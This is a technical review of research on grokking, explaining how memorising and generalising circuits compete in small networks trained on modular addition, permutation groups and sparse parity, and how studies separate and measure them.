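# Memorising and generalising circuits in transformers: how they compete and which one wins

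## Memorising and generalising: the problem and the terms

A neural network can learn to answer its training examples correctly either by memorising or by generalising. Such a network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in small steps until the outputs match the known answers. A network that memorises has in effect stored those answers and fails on new examples, while one that generalises computes the rule behind the answers and so gets new examples right as well. Researchers study the difference in small transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, because some small transformers memorise their training data first and begin to generalise only long after reaching perfect training accuracy.

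### Modular addition

The usual test case is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 50 + 60 gives 110, while 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 exceeds 113 by 17. The task is to compute a + b mod 113, where a and b can each take 113 values, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The experimenter picks some of these at random for training and keeps the rest for testing. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on 30% of the sums, about 3,830, and tested on the remaining 8,940 or so.

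A lookup table with 3,830 rows answers every training sum correctly. If 60 + 70 is not in the table, the answer has to be a guess, with one chance in 113 of being right. The rule "add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" answers every sum correctly, including those left out of training. Training accuracy, the share of training sums answered correctly, therefore doesn't distinguish the table from the rule, but test accuracy does because it is measured on the sums left out.

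In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) define a circuit as an internal mechanism of a network that maps inputs to outputs, and they consider only circuits that could do the whole task alone. A memorising circuit gets the training examples right by storing them, while a generalising circuit implements the task's rule (for modular addition, using sines and cosines). A network can contain both at once, and its output is then a mixture of the two circuits' outputs.

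The lookup table describes what a memorising circuit achieves, not how it works. Varma and colleagues say they do not understand the algorithm these networks use to memorise. They distinguish two varieties and count both as memorisation. A network may store a + b and b + a as separate facts, or it may give both the same answer. The second kind could get roughly three in ten of the unseen sums right in Nanda and colleagues' set-up, because the training set contained the same sums with the numbers swapped.

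### Late generalisation in the first experiments

The question of how a network gets from one circuit to the other goes back to *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights (not counting its input and output tables) on a dozen operations. These included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no ordering, so it could learn the structure of arithmetic only from how the symbols combined in the examples.

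Their most extreme run trained a network on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Accuracy on the other half of the equations stayed barely above chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to approach perfection. The error on these unseen equations, measured by the loss explained below, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall for good. Power and colleagues named this grokking, and the word now means delayed generalisation, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. A sudden rise in test accuracy is not grokking if training accuracy rises at the same time.

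The amount of training data had a large effect on the delay. For products of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues measured how many steps the network needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen products. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the products, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time by 40 to 50%. Over the whole of that range, this compounds to a wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data changed little, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. A smaller training set normally lowers the final accuracy, but within a certain range it stayed at 100% here. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training data and on unseen products rose more or less together, and the delay disappeared. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, one of the main puzzles Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) address is why the time to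 generalise grows without limit as the training set shrinks towards some critical size.

Networks that memorise their training data do not always go on to generalise. Power and colleagues' networks memorised the training equations for the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 but did not generalise to the remaining equations within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the full set.

Power and colleagues also compared a range of changes to the training procedure. Weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, more than halved the amount of data needed on the permutation task compared with most of the alternatives. However, they deliberately left it out of the million-step run on division, to show how late generalisation can begin. Grokking can therefore happen without weight decay, which counts against any explanation that relies on weight decay alone.

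Nanda and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simpler, single-layer network trained with weight decay on addition modulo 113. The network quickly fitted the 3,830 sums in its training set, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here is the same as one training step because each step used the whole set. Much of the later work studies this network or one very like it.

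### How a one-layer transformer answers a sum

The network receives a sum as a sequence of tokens, the units of text a transformer works on. The tokens are "a", "+", "b" and "=", though Nanda and colleagues leave out the plus sign, which carries no information when the operation is always the same. The network outputs its answer at the position of the equals sign.

The network first looks up each token's list of 128 numbers in a table, called the embedding, and adds a second list that depends on the token's position. At this stage, the list at each position depends only on that position and its token, so the list at the equals sign contains no information about a or b.

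The layer has four attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head assigns every token in the row a share that depends on which tokens are there, and the shares add up to one. The head then averages the tokens' lists in those proportions, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, and adds the product to the list at the equals sign. That list now contains information about both a and b.

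The next block is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, with 512 units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without this cut-off, the block could only add and scale its inputs. A last set of matrices turns the neurons' outputs into one score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

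Every adjustable number in the network, from the embedding table to the final matrices, counts as a weight. Adding up the sizes of the matrices in Nanda and colleagues' network gives roughly 226,000 weights. The network was trained on 3,830 sums, so it has ample room to store the answers.

### Why training continues after every answer is right

To adjust the weights, training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly, and accuracy does not. The standard choice is cross-entropy loss. It converts the logits into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, and then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. If z is the correct logit and z₁, z₂ and so on are the wrong ones, the loss on one example is

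log(1 + e^(z₁ − z) + e^(z₂ − z) + …)

and the training loss is the average over all training examples. Only the gaps between the correct logit and the wrong ones enter the formula. The following figures come from applying it to modular addition, on the assumption that all 112 wrong answers have the same logit.

| Lead of the correct logit | Probability of the correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
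| 0 | 0.9% | 4.73 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.74 |
| 5 | 57% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 0.0000002 |

With a lead of 1, the correct logit is already the highest, so the network gives the right answer, but the loss has barely come down. Varma and colleagues prove that once every training answer is right, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss, however large they already are. Each gap in the exponents is then negative, and multiplying all the logits by a factor greater than one makes every gap more negative, so every exponential shrinks. The finished network of Nanda and colleagues had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, about what a lead of 20 on every sum would give.

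A network can usually produce larger logits by having larger weights, and weight decay works against this. The overall size of the weights is the weight norm, written ||W||: the square root of the sum of the squares of all the weights. The textbook form of weight decay adds a penalty on the norm, so that training minimises

cross-entropy + (λ/2) ||W||²

where λ sets the strength of the decay. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a force of λ times the weight itself. Larger weights therefore feel a stronger pull, and the pull does not weaken as the answers improve.

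The push from cross-entropy weakens as the correct answer's logit pulls ahead. At a lead of 10, the correct answer already has a probability of 99.5%, so raising its logit further barely reduces the loss. Training can only settle where this push balances the pull of weight decay towards smaller weights. A network with perfect training accuracy and a very low loss may be far from that point. If another arrangement of its weights gives the same logits with a smaller norm, moving towards it lowers the total loss. One circuit could therefore replace another even when the network already gets every training example right.

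The formula with the penalty slightly simplifies the training procedure used in the experiments. Nanda and colleagues, Varma and colleagues, and Power and colleagues (in most of their runs) used AdamW, an optimiser (a procedure that uses the loss to update the weights). AdamW is a variant of Adam, which scales the change to each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients (the slopes of the loss with respect to the weight). If the penalty were part of the loss, Adam would rescale the decay too, and weights with large gradients would decay less than the rest. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) took the decay out of the loss and applied it directly to the weights. They also showed that for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, no penalty strength makes the two procedures equivalent.

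At each step, AdamW subtracts ηλ times each weight from that weight, where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Nanda and colleagues set η to 0.001 and λ to 1, so weight decay removes a thousandth of each weight at every step. A weight that the cross-entropy gradient does not maintain halves in about 690 steps, a short time compared with the 10,000 epochs their network took to generalise. The balance between the gradient and weight decay is broadly the same as in the formula, which theoretical work generally uses because it is easier to analyse.

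### What needs explaining

What are the memorising and generalising circuits, concretely, and how can one tell how much of each a network contains? Test accuracy is a poor measure of this because a generalising circuit may be present long before it is strong enough to determine the network's answers.

Varma and colleagues hypothesise that weight decay causes the generalising circuit to displace the memorising one. In their account, the generalising circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits for the same weight norm, so weight decay eventually favours it. They concede that this account is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay. There are also rival explanations. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a survey published the same year by Bertolotti and Cazzola found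 several broad types, with uneven support across tasks, architectures and training settings.

Delayed generalisation also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules. It is less clear whether the same competition between circuits causes it there. In modular addition, either circuit can reach perfect training accuracy by itself. Varma and colleagues point out that a language model instead needs many circuits that each contribute a part, such as spelling, grammar or arithmetic. Efficiency is harder to define for a circuit that cannot reach perfect training accuracy alone.

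## What the generalising circuit computes and how it grows

In modular addition, the generalising circuit turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and compares the total with the angle of every possible answer. Nanda and colleagues worked this out from the weights and activations (the numbers a network's units output) of their trained one-layer transformer. The network learned this method entirely through training, as they had built no trigonometry into it.

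### The algorithm

The numbers 0 to p − 1, where p is the modulus, can be placed at equal distances around a circle, so that adding b means moving b places round, as on a clock face. A full turn is 2π, so the number a is at the angle 2πa/p. Consecutive numbers can also be k places apart instead of one, which puts a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same circle. A trained network uses only a few of them, called its key frequencies.

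For each key frequency, the computation has three steps.

1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the coordinates of the two numbers on the circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The final matrices compare this total with the angle of each candidate answer c:
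   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

In the third step, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, so the network can store them as weights and only has to multiply by them and add. The logit for c is the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the key frequencies, with each term multiplied by its own constant. A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so every term peaks when c is the right answer.

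The second step is harder, because it needs products of quantities that depend on a with quantities that depend on b, and a matrix can only scale and add. Attention provides such products, because a head multiplies a token's content by that token's share of attention. In this network, the first number's share was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two of the four heads used this to form products at a single frequency. The other two passed on the sines and cosines of all the key frequencies, which made them larger. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay had kept the embedding small and that these two heads made up for it. The neurons' cut-off at zero also helps form products.

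### Why several frequencies help

If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the right answer is 8 mod 7 = 1. At frequency k, the circuit gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(8 − c)/7).

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

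With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.62, so its lead is only 0.38. Tripling that cosine would raise the lead to 1.13. Adding the other two frequencies instead raises it to 3.5, because wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the others. The loss depends only on the right answer's leads over the wrong ones, so spreading the same total amplitude over several frequencies lowers the loss much more than putting it all into one.

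The effect is stronger with p = 113, where neighbours on the circle are closer together. Any single frequency gives the right answer a lead of just 0.0015 over the best wrong one. But an answer that is wrong by 8, for example, scores 0.998 at k = 14 and −0.99 at k = 35. Adding the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues' network used, with equal weight, gives the right answer a score of 5 and no wrong answer more than about 2.6.

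### Evidence that the network uses this algorithm

The embedding had sizeable components at only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five key frequencies, and the remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' outputs onto these ten directions and found the sines and cosines of w(a + b) that the second step requires, which accounted for 93 to 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines at a single frequency, and products of two of them, accounted for over 85% of the variance. A sum of five cosines of the predicted form explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

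A close fit could still describe a by-product of the real computation, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the model's computation and measuring how much worse the model performed.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the neurons' sines and cosines of w(a + b) | 0.00000006 |
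| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' outputs | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network has a higher loss than the 4.73 that blind guessing gives. Removing everything except these directions lowers the loss, which means the parts outside the algorithm only add noise on unseen sums.

Four more runs from different random starting weights gave the same pattern, each with three or four key frequencies that differed from run to run. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay, including ones with two layers or other moduli. The cosines sometimes fit the logits less closely, explaining 84 to 92% of the variance in the two-layer networks and only 64% in one network trained on 80% of the sums.

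### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Applying the same ablations to copies of the network saved during training shows when the circuit formed. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures for this.

- Restricted loss is the loss that remains when one keeps only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies (and a constant) in the logits. It is low if the generalising circuit could answer well by itself.
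- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when one removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. It is low if the network could answer its training sums without the generalising circuit.

Excluded loss relies on the assumption that memorised answers do not follow a few regular waves. A memorising circuit should therefore be spread over all frequencies, so removing five of them should hardly affect it. The two measures estimate the circuits' strengths from how much removing frequencies worsens the model's predictions, whereas the method in the next section splits the logits between the circuits.

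The measures divided the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high and flat | rises | begins to fall |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Training loss and test loss barely moved during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, but excluded loss rose steadily. The network was therefore relying increasingly on the key frequencies to answer its training sums, and less on what it had memorised.

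The generalising circuit thus existed well before test accuracy jumped. The memorising circuit favours wrong answers on unseen sums, and its output was mixed with the generalising circuit's. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in the half-trained network, accuracy improved, so the network had already learned the rule. Test accuracy rose when the memorising circuit disappeared.

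*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason why smooth growth inside a network can look abrupt in its accuracy. The network's answer to an unseen sum becomes correct only when the correct logit overtakes the highest wrong one. If many sums reach that point at a similar circuit strength, gradual growth of the circuit corrects nearly all of them at once. This cannot fully explain the jump, because test loss has no such threshold and also fell abruptly during clean-up, so the removal of the memorising part must itself have been fairly quick.

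The sum of the squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and sharply during clean-up. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drives both phases. The falling sum is weak evidence on its own, but they also trained the network without weight decay. That network did not generalise, and its excluded loss did not rise, so no generalising circuit seems to have formed. Weight decay was not the only method that led to delayed generalisation. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, did so in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did.

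Both measures require knowing the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out in an overview of interpretability research that researchers usually derive *progress measures* of this kind by analysing the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues partly avoided this requirement by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which gives broadly similar curves. They could not predict when the jump would come. In their five runs, memorisation always ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

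### Other group operations

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse that undoes each element. The permutations of five objects form another group, with 120 elements, in which the order of the two inputs matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) showed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the trigonometric algorithm is a special case of a method that works for every finite group.

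The method uses a representation, which assigns each element a matrix so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for c. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix. The logit for c is the sum of the product's diagonal entries, which is largest for the identity. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane, and the diagonal entries add up to 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), the same cosine as before.

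Chughtai and colleagues looked most closely at a network trained on permutations of five objects, which used two representations. One represents each permutation as +1 or −1, depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it, and the other represents it as a 4 × 4 matrix. Together they explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and discarding the rest lowered the loss by 70%. Restricted and excluded loss showed the same three phases as in modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks of two designs on seven groups and found the method in all of them.

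The representations that the networks learned varied with the random starting weights, as the frequencies do in modular addition. In 50 runs on the permutation task, the networks learned the usual 4 × 4 representation more often than a variant of the same size (the same matrices multiplied by the sign of the permutation), although the variant performs better for a given weight norm. Both circuits generalise, so the result does not contradict the claim that weight decay favours generalising circuits over memorising ones. It does show that networks can learn a circuit with smaller outputs for its norm when training reaches that circuit more easily.

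Stander and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered networks trained on permutation groups and described them differently, in terms of cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, all permutations that send the first object to the third place form one coset. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) reconciled the two descriptions. If so, the disagreement is over how best to describe the circuit and doesn't undermine the finding that it is structured and generalises.

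Jeong and colleagues also tested how much of the delay comes from building the embedding. Their networks memorised permutation products within 390 steps and generalised at a median of 64,050 steps. The representation these networks need occupies 16 of the 120 dimensions available to the embedding, and the researchers could compute these 16 from the multiplication table before training. When they confined the embedding to these dimensions, the median fell to 150 steps. Even a network they adjusted only once, at the start, generalised within 270 steps. Some speed-up was expected because the intervention supplies part of the solution, but its size suggests that finding the right embedding takes up nearly all of the delay. In networks trained without the intervention, the embedding moved towards the same 16 dimensions long before test accuracy rose, which agrees with the gradual circuit formation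 in modular addition.

### Clocks, pizzas and competing frequencies

Even for modular addition, there is more than one circular algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues call the method described above the clock. They found that networks similar to Nanda and colleagues' often use another algorithm, the pizza, and that small changes in a network's width or attention strength can cause a sharp switch between the two. Networks often ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

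The pizza algorithm adds the coordinates of the two points on the circle instead of multiplying them. By a standard identity,

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

so the result does contain the sum a + b, but its strength depends on the difference a − b. The signal almost vanishes if the two points lie on opposite sides of the circle. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derive the same weakness for a two-layer network without attention, in which the signal in the logits carries the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2). For 3 + 5 modulo 7, this factor is 0.39 at k = 1, 0.05 at k = 2 and 0.81 at k = 3. A network that relied on k = 2 alone would have almost nothing to go on for this sum, which gives the pizza a second reason to use several frequencies.

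He and colleagues also explain how training selects the frequencies. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. All the frequencies grow, but those that are already larger, and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights line up better, grow faster. A small initial advantage therefore compounds until one frequency dominates the neuron. They prove this for small starting weights and for neurons that square their input, and observe the same outcome with ordinary neurons. This process would explain why different random starts lead to different key frequencies.

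This competition within each neuron does not determine how many frequencies survive in the network as a whole. He and colleagues' 512-neuron network, trained on every sum modulo 23, used all 11 possible frequencies, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformers kept three to five out of 56. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also reports that, at a modulus of 31, a reference network and one trained with a modified learning rule both relied on a small set of frequencies. According to He and colleagues, Kunin and colleagues (2025) explain how such features emerge as a trade-off between a benefit that idle neurons maximise and a cost that active neurons minimise.

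When He and colleagues trained on only 75% of the sums, with weight decay, their network memorised first and generalised later. Their account differs from Nanda and colleagues' in two ways. The weight norm was still growing when test loss began to fall, whereas in the transformer it had been shrinking for thousands of epochs. The memorising network also already contained the waves in a distorted form. Several frequencies grew together in each neuron, and weight decay later removed all but the strongest. In that network, generalisation looks more like pruning a single untidy circuit than like one circuit displacing another. The idea of two separate, competing circuits may therefore fit some networks better than others.

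### Measurements taken too early

The clean-up phase shows that a network keeps changing around the time it starts to generalise. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured how long such changes continue afterwards, using the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. To compute it, one squares the strength of each direction (its singular value), divides each square by the sum of the squares, and raises e to the power of the entropy of the resulting shares. An embedding that uses ten directions equally has an effective rank of 10, and one that uses a single direction has an effective rank of 1.

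Truong trained small MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, fixing the weight norm at a different level in each set of runs. In the networks that generalised fastest on addition, the effective rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% and later settled near 7. Across the settings that generalised fully, the early measurement overestimated the final rank by a factor of three to five. Compression took about 17,000 to 18,000 more steps, roughly as long as the network had taken to generalise. Early measurements can also hide differences between settings. Two neighbouring settings had ranks of 46 and 48 at 90% test accuracy but ended at 42 and 12, and the one that ended at 42 never generalised completely.

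One-layer transformers showed the same effect on a smaller scale, with early readings 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. In one comparison, adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network, delayed the compression, so that only 25% of it was complete at generalisation instead of 87%. That comparison used few runs, and Truong treats only the direction of the change as established.

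Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which another measure, of how well a network's Fourier components are synchronised, reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before generalisation. Whether a circuit appears complete, or simple, at the moment of generalisation therefore depends on what the researcher measured, and the safest check is to train for much longer and measure again. Truong does not identify a published study that drew a false conclusion from measuring too early. Nanda and colleagues' description of the trigonometric circuit avoids this problem because they analysed the network after 40,000 epochs of training, 26,000 epochs after clean-up had ended.

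## Separating the two mechanisms inside one network

Any network's logits can be split into a part that follows the rule and a remainder, so this split alone does not show that the network contains two circuits. To count as a memorising circuit, the remainder should answer the training examples but fail on unseen ones, and the network should still follow the rule without it. Even then, the two circuits might share neurons.

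### Splitting the logits

Varma and colleagues split the logits of a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, using a method from Chughtai and colleagues. They run the network on every sum and put all its logits into one list. With modulus p there are p² sums and p possible answers to each, so the list has p³ entries, about 1.44 million for p = 113.

A circuit that used the trigonometric algorithm at a single frequency k would produce a list in which the entry for the sum a + b and the answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p. There are 56 such lists, one for each frequency. They are orthogonal, so one can measure how much of each the network's logits contain without interference from the others. If Z is the network's list, and uₖ is the list for frequency k rescaled to length 1, then

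generalising part = (Z · u₁) u₁ + (Z · u₂) u₂ + … + (Z · u₅₆) u₅₆

memorising part = Z − generalising part

The sum covers all 56 frequencies, so the method works without knowing the key frequencies in advance. Varma and colleagues measured the strength of each part by the logit it gives to the correct answer. They tracked both parts through one randomly chosen run.

| Step | State of the network |
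|---|---|
| 200 | Training accuracy is perfect, test loss has risen, and the weight norm is at its maximum |
| 1,500 | The generalising part's correct logit has overtaken the memorising part's |
| 3,500 | Test loss starts to fall |
| 6,000 | The network generalises well |

The generalising part was therefore ahead for about 2,000 steps before test loss began to fall. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the correct logits of both parts rose while the weight norm fell. Varma and colleagues suggest that training was removing weights that contributed nothing. After about step 4,000, the memorising part's correct logit was close to zero and the generalising part's was shrinking, yet test loss kept falling. They think the memorising part had still been raising the logits of wrong answers on unseen sums, and that training was now removing this effect, as in the clean-up phase that Nanda and colleagues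 described.

Varma and colleagues call these measures an imperfect proxy for several reasons. They do not understand the memorising algorithm, so they cannot look for it directly and must assume that everything outside the 56 lists belongs to it. Their measure of strength ignores the wrong answers' logits, although the loss depends on the gap between those logits and the correct answer's. On the training sums, both circuits favour the correct answer, so the projection tends to attribute some of the memorising circuit's output to the generalising one.

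A simple calculation shows how large this last error can be. Suppose a network is only a lookup table, which gives the correct answer a logit of 10 on the 30% of sums in its training set and sets every other logit to 0. The projection assigns the generalising part a correct-answer logit of about 3 on every sum, which leaves a remainder of about 7 on the training sums and −3 on the others. The method would report a weak generalising circuit in a network that has none, because the table agrees with the rule on 30% of the sums and the projection averages over all of them. If the training set contained every sum, the table and the rule would have identical outputs, and no analysis of the logits could distinguish them.

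Varma and colleagues saw signs of such an error in their results. In runs where test accuracy had stalled at a middling level, the memorising part's logit for the correct answer was strongly negative on the training sums, which is implausible for a circuit that answers those sums correctly.

The remainder can also contain by-products of the rule. He et al. analyse an idealised two-layer network whose neurons square their input and cover all frequencies evenly. They prove that the network raises the logit of a + b (mod p) and also produces peaks about half as high at 2a and 2b (mod p). For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer is 1 and the extra peaks are at 6 and 3. These extra peaks are orthogonal to all 56 lists, so the method would count them as memorisation even though the network has stored nothing. The peaks may be smaller in a transformer, where attention can multiply the two inputs directly.

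The decomposition is therefore more reliable for tracking changes within one run than for measuring how much a network has memorised. It also describes only the outputs, so it cannot show whether different weights produce the two parts.

### A few neurons take over

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for the two mechanisms in separate groups of neurons. They used a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons rather than a transformer. Its task was sparse parity. Each input is a row of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network has to learn which positions matter from 1,000 training examples.

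To find the neurons that determine the network's predictions, Merrill and colleagues rank all 1,000 by the size of their incoming weights and remove the smallest first. They stop at the smallest group that still gives the same predictions as the full network. This group was large before the network generalised, then shrank by orders of magnitude as test loss fell. Across five runs, it ended with six neurons three times and eight neurons twice.

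These sizes are a clue to what the small group computes. Three numbers that are each +1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons that each respond to one combination can solve the task. Merrill and colleagues also construct a solution with six neurons. They suspect that their networks use variants of these two designs, but they did not confirm this from the weights. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the runs found it.

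Merrill and colleagues then traced the final group back through training and compared it with all the other neurons and with a random group of the same size. The three groups had similar average weight norms until shortly before test accuracy rose. The final group's norm then grew rapidly, while the norms of most other neurons decayed towards zero. The neurons with the largest norms during memorisation grew slightly before they also decayed. On the test set, the final group alone came to reproduce the full network's predictions, while the remaining neurons reproduced them less and less well.

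This would be expected if training moved weight norm from one circuit to another. The experiment shows which neurons determine the predictions, but it is weaker evidence that the other neurons form a memorising circuit, because Merrill and colleagues compared the groups on test examples and did not report whether the large group alone could answer the training examples. They attribute the shrinking to weight decay, which dominates training once the network fits the training data. A run with a tenth of the weight decay gave consistent results, but they report no results without weight decay.

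### Subnetworks that generalise early

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, asked whether a network would generalise sooner if it had only the connections it eventually needs. They trained a small network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, then removed the 60% of its weights closest to zero. They reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained the network again. They call this smaller network a grokked ticket, after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large networks contain small subnetworks that train well by themselves.

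The ticket's test accuracy rose at almost the same time as its training accuracy. Its neurons already had regular wave patterns after 2,000 epochs, when the weights of the full network still looked random. Tickets also shortened the delay before generalisation in transformers and on other tasks, including sparse parity. Tickets pruned from the full network before epoch 25,000, when it had not yet fully generalised, did not fully generalise either.

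A ticket has fewer weights than the full network and so a smaller norm. Minegishi and colleagues tested whether either difference explained its speed. They scaled down the starting weights of full networks to match the ticket's norm, and these networks took much longer to generalise. They also removed the same share of weights by four methods that do not use a trained network. None of the resulting networks generalised faster than the full one. The speed-up therefore depends on which connections remain.

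Minegishi and colleagues conclude that weight norm is not enough to explain delayed generalisation. Their control rules out a smaller starting norm as the reason the ticket generalises faster, but it does not test whether the generalising circuit is more efficient. The ticket's remaining connections may help because they favour an efficient circuit. They also carry information from a network that had already solved the task, so some speed-up was to be expected. The same is true of the embedding that Jeong and colleagues confined to the right dimensions.

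The set of connections that pruning would keep changed most between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was also changing fastest. This seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the generalising circuit forms long before test accuracy rises. But pruning keeps the largest weights, and early in training many of these may belong to the memorising circuit, so the measure could miss a generalising circuit that is present but still weak.

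In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues froze the weights of a network that had memorised its training data. They then used the edge-popup algorithm to learn from that data which weights to switch off, and compared this with ordinary training from the same point.

| Test accuracy after | 600 epochs | 1,000 epochs | 1,400 epochs | 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
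| Switching weights off only | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Both together | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Switching weights off raised test accuracy to 92% without changing any of the remaining weights. A working generalising circuit may already have been hidden in the memorising network, or edge-popup may have assembled one, since choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of learning. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) had shown that the algorithm can find well-performing subnetworks even among random weights.

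### Training on wrong labels

When every training label is correct, the memorising and generalising circuits give the same answers on the training set, so they are hard to tell apart there. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, removed this overlap by giving some training sums random wrong answers. A network can reproduce these answers only by memorising them, because the general rule gives the correct ones.

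In one study, the main network had two layers and 500 neurons that square their input. It learned addition modulo 97 from half of all possible sums, and about 1,650 of these (35%) had wrong labels. Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all unseen sums correctly. A trained network can therefore memorise and generalise at the same time.

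To find out what each neuron did, Doshi and colleagues measured how closely its weights follow a single wave. They split the weights into frequency components, then divided the sum of the components' fourth powers by the square of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if a single component makes up the weights, and 1/p if p components contribute equally. The neurons fell into two clusters, one with high ratios and one with low. They then removed neurons one at a time, in order of this ratio.

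| Neurons removed | Accuracy on unseen sums | Accuracy on correctly labelled training sums | Wrong labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Least wave-like first | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Most wave-like first | Falls | Falls | Stays high |

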